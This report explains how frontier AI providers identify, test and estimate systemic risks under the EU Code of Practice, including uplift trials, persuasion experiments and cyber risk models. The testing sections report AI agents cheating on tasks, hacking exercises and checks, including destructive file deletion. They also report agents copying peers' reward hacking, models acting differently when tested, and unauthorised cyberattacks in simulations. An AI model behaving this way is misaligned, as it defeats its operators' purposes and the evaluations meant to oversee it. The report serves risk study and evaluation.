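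The Code also suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups. Parents, teachers and patients may notice that people are relying on chatbots long before anyone records an incident. These methods are less useful for identifying rare disasters or abilities that no model has yet. They may also miss manipulation, since it works best on people who don't realise it is happening.

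Incident data are useful because they describe real events. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how information on real-world use could support risk assessments. But this information arrives after release, and it is least useful for the disasters that a provider most needs to prevent, because they have no precedent. It also omits harms that nobody connects with AI, as may happen when a doctor treats a patient for depression without asking about chatbots.

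Open-ended testing lets testers explore a model without a fixed question, so it can reveal a surprising ability before release. It is poor at detecting harm that takes months to develop. The Code requires this testing as part of analysing each risk already identified, so a provider that followed the text literally could explore its model only in connection with hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The provider should do some of this testing before the list of risks is final, and add any new risks it finds.

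Since the methods fail in different ways, a provider should use several. It can also get a rough idea of how much it has missed by borrowing a technique that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately. Suppose that one finds 20 risks, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are about half of the total:

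20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two teams found 25 risks, which suggests that they missed about five. They probably missed more, because two teams from the same company tend to overlook the same risks. One team should therefore include outsiders and use different methods from the other.

### What the published frameworks cover

Companies' published frameworks contain little about finding unlisted risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 47 percent. Most frameworks scored close to zero on finding previously unknown risks because they concentrated on risk categories fixed in advance.

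These scores measure what companies commit to in writing, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry. But that doesn't explain the gap between 16 and 47 percent, because other AI companies had already adopted the missing practices.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good test of the Code's second route, because it is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. OpenAI describes a "holistic" process that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. The process identifies the four specified risks and no others, in wording that often follows the Code closely.

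OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may help to explain this. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The harm to the 5,000 Heron users would not meet that test, because each user falls ill separately. The word "includes" means the definition could cover other kinds of severe harm, but OpenAI names no category for them.

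Of the four categories, OpenAI estimates probability and severity for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives tables of risk tiers only for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for coordinated campaigns, which a company may recognise only from the behaviour of many accounts. But the Code requires an estimate for every identified risk, and a provider relying on monitoring can't know before release whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last.

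Other companies' frameworks don't go much further:

| Framework | Risks covered | How the company looks for others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | The Code's four | General assessment with outside advice |
| Google, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment | Continues to assess whether other areas could produce severe risks |
| Anthropic's compliance framework, as described in July 2026 | The Code's four, with sabotage alongside loss of control | Studies some other risks separately |
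| Meta, July 2025 | Most urgently, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons | Holds expert workshops and designs tests for new scenarios |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | No specific process |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the Code's sequence. The company identifies potential risks, analyses their characteristics and decides which could be severe, using internal taxonomies and outside research. The framework doesn't explain how Google narrowed a wide range of risks to these four areas. Google calls its work on manipulation exploratory, but it defines a level of ability that would call for safeguards, which a model reaches if it could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm.

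Anthropic's compliance framework covers the four specified risks. The company says it also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside that framework. This work may be good, but it doesn't automatically lead to scenarios, acceptance criteria and a release decision.

Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, had the clearest procedure for finding new risks among the five companies whose frameworks the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025. But its criteria for adding a risk were so narrow that its workshops were unlikely to add any that weren't catastrophic. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

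The signatories may still be following the Code. They must identify risks for each model, but a framework needs only a high-level description of the process, so a fifth risk might appear in a confidential Model Report. But if several companies searched across all five types of risk and found nothing beyond the four they had to assess anyway, they should be able to explain why. They could do this simply by following METR's template, in which a company publishes the risks it considered for each model and its reasons for including or excluding each one.

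### How long the list should be

There are good reasons to keep the list short. A serious evaluation of one risk may need a month of work, specialists and independent testers, and few people are qualified to test for biological weapons. A provider that has to evaluate 20 risks might end up running a superficial questionnaire on each. Some risks are also hard to measure. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a computer, and two companies can compare results, but it is much harder to define the level at which a model does too much damage to democratic debate. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a similar restriction for legislation, under which the duties of frontier developers would focus on four risk categories, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

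A compulsory list can also make companies look at risks they would otherwise leave out. In the spring of 2025, neither Anthropic's commitments nor OpenAI's tracked categories included manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison. By mid-2026 both companies' compliance frameworks covered it, while the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy still didn't. The Code is probably why the frameworks cover it. But OpenAI's thin treatment of manipulation shows that a company can list a risk without assessing it in depth.

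Critics have attacked the choice of risks as well as the length of the list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, argued that the list in the first draft of the Code favoured catastrophic risks despite little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology (CDT (2024)). It wanted providers to spend their limited resources on better-documented harm to fundamental rights. The argument about evidence is now weaker for cyber offence, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But CDT's concern about priorities had some merit, since the final Code moved discrimination and privacy to the route where a provider can filter them out.

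The provider decides whether a fifth risk belongs on the list, and it has a financial incentive to leave it off, because adding it means paying for more scenarios, tests and safeguards. If every large company lists only four risks, each can cite the others as evidence that four is normal. The Code defines "best practice" by what providers accept among themselves, although under the Code they are also expected to go beyond that.

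The arguments from depth and measurement justify giving some risks more attention than others, but not leaving the rest off the list. The Code already lets providers vary the depth of an assessment with the danger, and use other criteria for an unspecified risk that doesn't suit measurable tiers. Heron's provider could spend most of its testing budget on hacking and biology and still run a modest study of users who talk to the model for hours each day. If the study found nothing worrying, the provider would have a reason to do less next time.

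## Testing what the model can do and tends to do

Once the provider has written scenarios for each risk, it has to find out whether its model could do what they describe. The Code of Practice calls for tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do (its propensities), what its tools and access make possible, and what effects it has on people. Testers can't act out most scenarios, because the result would be a weapon or a crime, so they have to design safer tests that still provide the information they need.

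### From a scenario to a test

To test whether a model would help the two biology graduates in the earlier scenario, who want to make a weapon but have no laboratory experience, testers first break the plan into steps and pick out those where people without help usually fail. If the graduates could find the answer in a textbook, the model adds little. The testers then replace each dangerous step with a harmless one that needs the same skills. They decide in advance what counts as success and choose a comparison group, normally similar people with internet access but no model.

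The choice of task and the choice of comparison group can both change a test's result. If testers replace a dangerous step with a harmless one that is easier, the test exaggerates the danger. If the comparison group has no internet access, almost any model will look dangerous.

One scenario can also lead to several kinds of test, at very different costs:

| Kind of test | What testers do for the two graduates | Cost | What it can't show |
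|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask the model expert questions about laboratory problems | Low, if software can mark the answers | Whether a beginner could use the answers |
| Agent task | Give the model a computer and let it carry out part of the planning alone | Moderate, because engineers must build the environment | What would happen at the laboratory bench |
| Red-teaming | Have skilled people try to get past the safeguards | Moderate to high, and it recurs with each model | How often ordinary users would get through |
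| Human uplift study | Give beginners the practical work, some with the model and some without | Very high, and it can take months | What a later model or a more skilled user could do |

To mark a multiple-choice test, software only has to check which option the model rates as most probable. El Filali and Bedar warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that this can reward familiarity with the format instead of sound reasoning. Written answers are closer to real use but harder to mark. Experts mark them best but are slow and expensive. A second AI model can mark them cheaply but has its own biases.

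Agent tasks show whether a model can act on what it knows, provided the environment works. El Filali and Bedar give the example of instructions that leave out a file path that the marking software requires. A model that fails such a task may have failed only because it guessed the wrong path.

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find weaknesses, and its results depend heavily on the attackers. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. A company that relied on one participant chosen at random would therefore probably have concluded that the models were secure.

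A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. This kind of study comes closest to the question in the scenario because it includes the mistakes people make when they ask the model for help and when they follow its advice.

### The Code's standards for a good test

The Code sets four main quality standards for the tests in a full assessment. In the text that Zacherl reprints, they amount to the following:

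- Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. Testers need enough runs, must keep the test questions out of the training data, and should read through what the model actually did.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The provider can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.
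- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.
- Adequate elicitation means that testers have worked hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools, more computing power per answer or extra training. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and the tools that customers are likely to give the model.

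These standards can conflict. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which protects internal validity but stops outsiders from repeating the tests. To get around this, the Code suggests that the provider give the AI Office the data and code securely. The conflict between internal and external validity is harder to resolve, because the controls that improve internal validity also make an experiment less like real life.

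Internal validity can fail badly even in simple tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5 percent of a set of hacking exercises, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

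### What a failed attempt proves

A test score earned without cheating is a lower bound on a model's ability. When a model fails a task, testers know only that they didn't get it to succeed with the prompts, tools and time they had. Someone else may later get better results from the same model.

A model may fail a test simply because it refused the task or because a bug in the testing software stopped it halfway. The Code tells providers to give testers enough engineering support to find such problems, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

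Chance matters too. Suppose that testers have Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, attempt a break-in 10 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

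(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26

Ten failures are thus compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four. More runs bring the limit down:

| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

From about 30 runs upwards, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

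A limit of 3 percent applies to each attempt, and attackers can try again. At that rate, 50 attempts have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters a great deal if an attacker needs only one way into a computer network and can automate the attempts, but less if each failure uses up scarce materials or alerts the police.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real attempts. Testers learn little about other exercises from a hundred runs of one exercise. If they run 10 exercises 10 times each, they have the equivalent of between 10 and 100 independent observations, depending on how much the exercises differ. More runs can't make up for poor elicitation, because a model that lacks a tool it needs will fail all 3,000 times.

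### Beginners in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help for beginners in a laboratory used a scenario much like that of the two graduates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models help novices produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They set five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. They used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

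The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used a model.

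Four of the people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

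The trial had little power to detect a difference because so few people finished in either group. Its main result, "no significant difference", therefore does not show that the models gave no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the success rate they saw among people without models, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

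Elicitation was also limited. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner couldn't easily spot the errors. More practised users might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those on sale in December 2026.

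For tasks done on a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result, with AI models raising beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the difference is easy to understand, because a model can supply missing knowledge as text, while steady hands and recognizing healthy cells take practice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

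The result a provider should rely on depends on its scenario. The laboratory trial is the better guide for two graduates working alone, though it left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory. The computer-based result may be more relevant for a group that has a skilled technician but lacks specialist knowledge. A provider that ran only one of these studies could report a large uplift or hardly any, depending on which it chose.

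Time and labour limit the choice in practice. Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the trial's eight weeks were about twice the 20 business days that the Code considers enough for most evaluations. A provider can hardly fit such a trial between finishing a model and releasing it, so it would have to run the trial on an earlier model and argue that the result still applies. That is difficult to argue when each new model is markedly more capable.

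### Covert and open persuasion

The choice of scenario mattered even more in an experiment on persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

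For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

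Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from chance, though a more sensitive scale based on three questions gave some evidence of a small effect.

The covert arguments often did not reach participants. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

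Rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people who received a covert argument because of the experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert remarks were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers measured opinion immediately after the open conversation, while a covert remark could be weeks old. But even among users with an opening for such a remark in the previous day, the effect was less than a third of that of the open conversation.

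The low figure is the better guide for a provider worried that someone might secretly change a popular chatbot's instructions. Such a plan could also backfire, because users in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The high figure is more relevant to a campaign that draws people into long political conversations, or to voters who ask a chatbot to argue a case. Velez and colleagues recommend that future tests measure both how often users encounter persuasion in ordinary use and how well it works when they do.

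Neither figure covers every form of manipulation. The researchers deliberately kept the covert instructions mild and didn't train the model to be more persuasive, so a determined company might achieve more. But they also chose a topic on which views should be easy to change. Even a shift of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

### Why tendencies need separate tests

In the weapons scenario, the user wants to do harm and the model only has to be able to help. In many loss-of-control scenarios, nobody asks for the harm, so the danger also depends on what the model tends to do unprompted. Testers have to measure this tendency separately. One genuine success in 100 runs is enough to show that a model can do something, but to describe a tendency, testers need to know how often the model does it under realistic conditions.

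Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means satisfying the check, or reaching the stated goal, in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

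The results differ greatly. The rates for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Ability doesn't explain these differences, since any of these models can delete a file. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, although it broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A provider that looked only at ability would rank it among the most dangerous models and miss the problem with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ability still affects how much damage each lapse can do. A model with a cheating rate of 0.8 percent would cheat in 8,000 out of a million similar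 tasks.

A good score on one test of behaviour also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this closely related model attempted unauthorised cyberattacks more often than earlier OpenAI models when testers switched off its cyber safeguards.

A model can behave quite differently when it works with other agents than when it works alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 percent cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when its label showed that it had not been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating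 neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Providers therefore need to test a model in teams if customers will use it that way.

Cheating is hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot it, and both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. This should make the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model might also find one that nobody planted.

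### Combining ability tests with safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though it doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's position. It proposes deciding which models pose systemic risk by measuring both their general ability and their results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for harmful answers or behaviour. Vanschoren argues that both are needed because a highly capable model can be safe and a less capable one dangerous.

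Vanschoren suggests two rounds of testing to keep costs down. Every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap ability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to more expensive safety tests if it exceeded an ability threshold, raised concerns in the quick checks, or was meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis.

Screening models with quick checks first would save money, but those checks don't cover weapons, so they could miss a model with modest general ability and unusual skill in biology. Safety benchmarks are meant to detect just this kind of model. Adding a few questions on biology and hacking to the first round would cost little and make such a miss less likely.

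Vanschoren also found large gaps in the existing benchmarks. Tests for cybersecurity were fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests, many of which cover only narrow topics or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Most research had focused on harmful content such as biased text, while the Code puts more weight on misuse and security. Companies lacked common standards, which made their results hard to compare, although the AI Act requires "standardised protocols and tools" for evaluation.

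Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Gray Swan alone now publishes 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Manipulation is still hard to test cheaply. One of Vanschoren's examples is MakeMePay, an OpenAI benchmark in which one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money. Testers can repeat it as often as they like, but it doesn't measure how a human would respond, or how often a chatbot would get the chance to persuade someone.

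## Estimating probability and severity

A test can show how often Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, breaks into a practice network. The real harm Heron does also depends on how many criminals attempt attacks, how many of them use Heron, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage each successful attack does. The Code of Practice therefore tells providers to combine test results with outside information. The provider first traces the chain of events from the model to the harm (risk modelling), then estimates how probable and severe that harm is (risk estimation).

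The Code asks for "state of the art" methods for estimating probability and severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on what those methods are.

### Information from outside the model

Some of the missing figures come from incident data. Police forces, government agencies and security companies publish statistics on how often attacks happen and what they cost. These statistics are incomplete because victims keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations and criminals rarely publicise their failures.

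As a result, estimates of the total damage from cybercrime differ widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide. The larger figure includes spending on defence and has a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

A provider also needs to know how many attackers there are and how skilled they are. Security companies try to find this out by tracking criminal groups. The Code, as reprinted by Zacherl, suggests market analysis, for example of what rival models can do. If a free rival gives attackers the same help, they lose little when Heron refuses. Where no records exist, the provider has to ask experts.

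The developer must also decide exactly which event's probability it is estimating. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same harm can look improbable or very likely depending on this choice. Suppose one conversation with Heron in a billion contributes to a serious injury, and people have two billion conversations with it a year. The risk per conversation is negligible, but the chance of at least one such injury during the year is about 86 percent.

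### An invented cyber example

All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 400 attempts a year to break into a certain kind of company. Without Heron, 4 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The baseline is therefore

400 × 4% × $5 million = $80 million a year.

Now suppose that criminals use Heron in 30 percent of the attempts, and that these succeed 6 percent of the time. Each of the 120 assisted attempts is 2 percentage points more likely to succeed than before, so the model adds

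120 × (6% − 4%) × $5 million = $12 million a year.

To see which input matters most, the provider can change one at a time and leave the others alone:

| Input | Central value | Range | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 400 | 200 to 800 | $6 million to $24 million |
| Share of attempts that use the model | 30% | 15% to 60% | $6 million to $24 million |
| Cost per success | $5 million | $2.5 million to $10 million | $6 million to $24 million |
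| Success rate with the model | 6% | 4% to 12% | $0 to $48 million |

The estimate of added harm is most sensitive to the success rate with the model. Doubling any other input in the table doubles the added harm, but doubling this one quadruples it, because only the part of the rate above 4 percent counts toward added harm. If the true rate is 6.6 percent instead of 6 percent, the added harm is $15.6 million, 30 percent more than estimated.

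This input is also very hard to measure. Testers would need about 1,900 attempts with the model and another 1,900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 6 percent success rate from a 4 percent one, by the usual standard of statistical significance. The attempts would also have to resemble real attacks on defended companies. A provider is more likely to have a few dozen runs on practice networks and some expert opinions.

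Safeguards can reduce the added harm. If they return three quarters of the assisted attempts to the baseline rate of 4 percent, only 30 attempts still benefit and the added harm falls from $12 million to $3 million. If they work on only half, it falls to $6 million.

The example holds the number of attempts at 400, but Heron may also enable people to attack who could not have done so before, and this effect could be larger than any of these. If they make 100 attempts a year and 6 percent succeed, the attacks cost $30 million. All of that counts as added harm, because none of these attacks would have happened without the model.

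### Chains, trees and networks

A single success rate for a cyberattack covers several steps. The attacker has to get into the network, run malicious software, gain wider access and find something worth stealing. A causal chain lists these steps in order. An event tree starts from one event, such as a criminal finding an unpatched server, and branches according to whether each defence holds or fails. A fault tree starts from the final harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to Jackson and colleagues, event trees and fault trees were first used on a large scale in a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety.

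If an attack succeeds only when every step does, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. It puts the chances of success at five of the steps at 60, 50, 70, 65 and 80 percent. The chance of getting through all five is only 11 percent, and the remaining steps bring it down to 6.4 percent. Small improvements also compound. If AI raised each of the five chances by a tenth of its value, the combined chance would rise by 61 percent.

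If any one of several routes is enough to succeed, the analyst calculates the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from 1. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and a 20 percent chance through a software flaw has an overall chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, or 44 percent, if the two are independent.

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps can give the wrong probability when success at each step depends on a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose that half of all attackers are experts, who complete each of two steps 90 percent of the time, and half are beginners, who complete each step 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is 50 percent for each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. The true figure is 41 percent, because the experts usually complete both steps.

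A Bayesian network can prevent this mistake. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show what influences what. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Here "attacker's skill" would be a node with arrows to both steps. The analyst can also update the whole network when new evidence arrives, such as a test score or an incident report. But a large network needs many probabilities, and experts find it hard to supply good ones.

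Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that dividing a risk model into narrow steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with tests. But a detailed model will miss some routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined figure may not correspond to any attack that could really happen.

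When data are missing, analysts can use structured expert elicitation. The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymized answers (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026). In the variant that Murray and colleagues use, experts privately give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their reasons and privately revise their figures.

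The analyst usually combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each expert's range for each input, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. The spread is worth reporting along with the average, because the average may be a figure that no expert predicted. For example, if three experts put Heron's assisted success rate at 4, 6 and 12 percent, their estimates imply added harm of $0, $12 million and $48 million, which averages $20 million.

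### Published models of AI misuse

Cybercrime is among the best-developed areas of AI risk modelling. In the most detailed of these studies, Murray and colleagues, eight of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios. These range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a leading state that steals missile designs. For each scenario they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the cost of a success. Their baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies was

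10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

They also checked whether the result made sense for the criminals. Each gang of ten would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they considered plausible.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts what each input would be if criminals had an AI model that could solve a given exercise and all the easier ones. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security specialists. They also had these simulated experts assess the ransomware scenario for comparison.

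With AI capabilities as of October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. It was below the baseline for state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of this decrease may be an artefact, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The decrease is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders real attackers.

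The estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates gave a 90 percent range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold difference. For an AI model able to solve all the chosen exercises, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed on the chances of success at each step but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 percent lower.

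The human experts also disagreed more among themselves about quantities than about probabilities. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation, since the LockBit gang asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought AI would let newcomers work without an established gang. This disagreement is about how criminals organise themselves, so a better hacking test can't settle it. But the answer could matter more than any test score, as the 100 extra attempts in the Heron example show.

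Some of the experts were not good at judging their own uncertainty. An expert who disagrees with most of the group has a reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between disagreement and range width was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI model without safeguards, and did not model improvements in defence. Their description of current AI is also more than a year old. Since GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, their estimates for a more capable model are probably more relevant.

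Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation and add an adjustment for how the provider releases the model. They set public access through a programming interface at 1. Restricted access scores lower, and a model that anyone can download and modify may score higher. They took the total cost of cybercrime from outside research but chose most of the other values themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate.

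Another approach is to estimate how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs. Murray and colleagues' methods paper describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who used more than 12,000 incidents to identify bottlenecks, meaning steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. This shows defenders where AI helps attackers most, but it doesn't estimate harm.

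These studies offer little independent confirmation of one another, because Anterola and colleagues follow the SaferAI method and Murray also co-wrote the workshop paper on open problems.

### Scores, matrices and distributions

The Code lets providers express an estimate in words, numbers or both. The table shows how an estimate of the added harm from Heron might look in four formats. The example entries are again invented.

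| Format | The Heron example | What speaks for it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal score | "Moderate" | It is quick and suits thin evidence | Readers give the same word different meanings |
| Verbal matrix | "Likely" × "medium" | It separates probability from severity | Very different risks can share a cell |
| Matrix with numbers | 50–90% chance of $1–50 million in damage | Outsiders can compare it with other risks and check it later | The result depends on where the provider draws the boundaries |
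| Probability distribution | Most likely $12 million, with a 90% range of $0 to $48 million | It shows how uncertain the estimate is | It can look like a measurement when it rests on a few opinions |

Verbal scores are hard to prove wrong. If a provider predicts that its model will increase cybercrime "moderately", almost any later figure will fit.

Risk matrices can hide large differences between risks in the same cell. Suppose one cell covers probabilities of 1 to 10 percent and damage of $10 million to $1 billion. The expected harm of a risk in that cell could be anywhere from $100,000 to $100 million. A provider can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it into separate scenarios. Ten scenarios with a 2 percent chance each may all count as "unlikely", but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 percent.

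An average can be just as misleading. In the Heron example, each successful attack might cost about $5 million, or 99 percent of them might cost $1 million and the other 1 percent $400 million. The average is almost the same, but in the second case most years would cost far less than the $80 million baseline, while about one year in seven would bring at least one $400 million disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such rare, extreme losses badly, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a given amount.

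A provider can state how good its evidence is, whichever format it chooses. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which assessors give subjective probabilities and rate the knowledge behind them as strong, moderate or weak. Heron's provider might rate its knowledge of past attacks as moderate and its knowledge of the assisted success rate as weak. A reader would then know that the $12 million figure depends mainly on the provider's weak knowledge of the assisted success rate.

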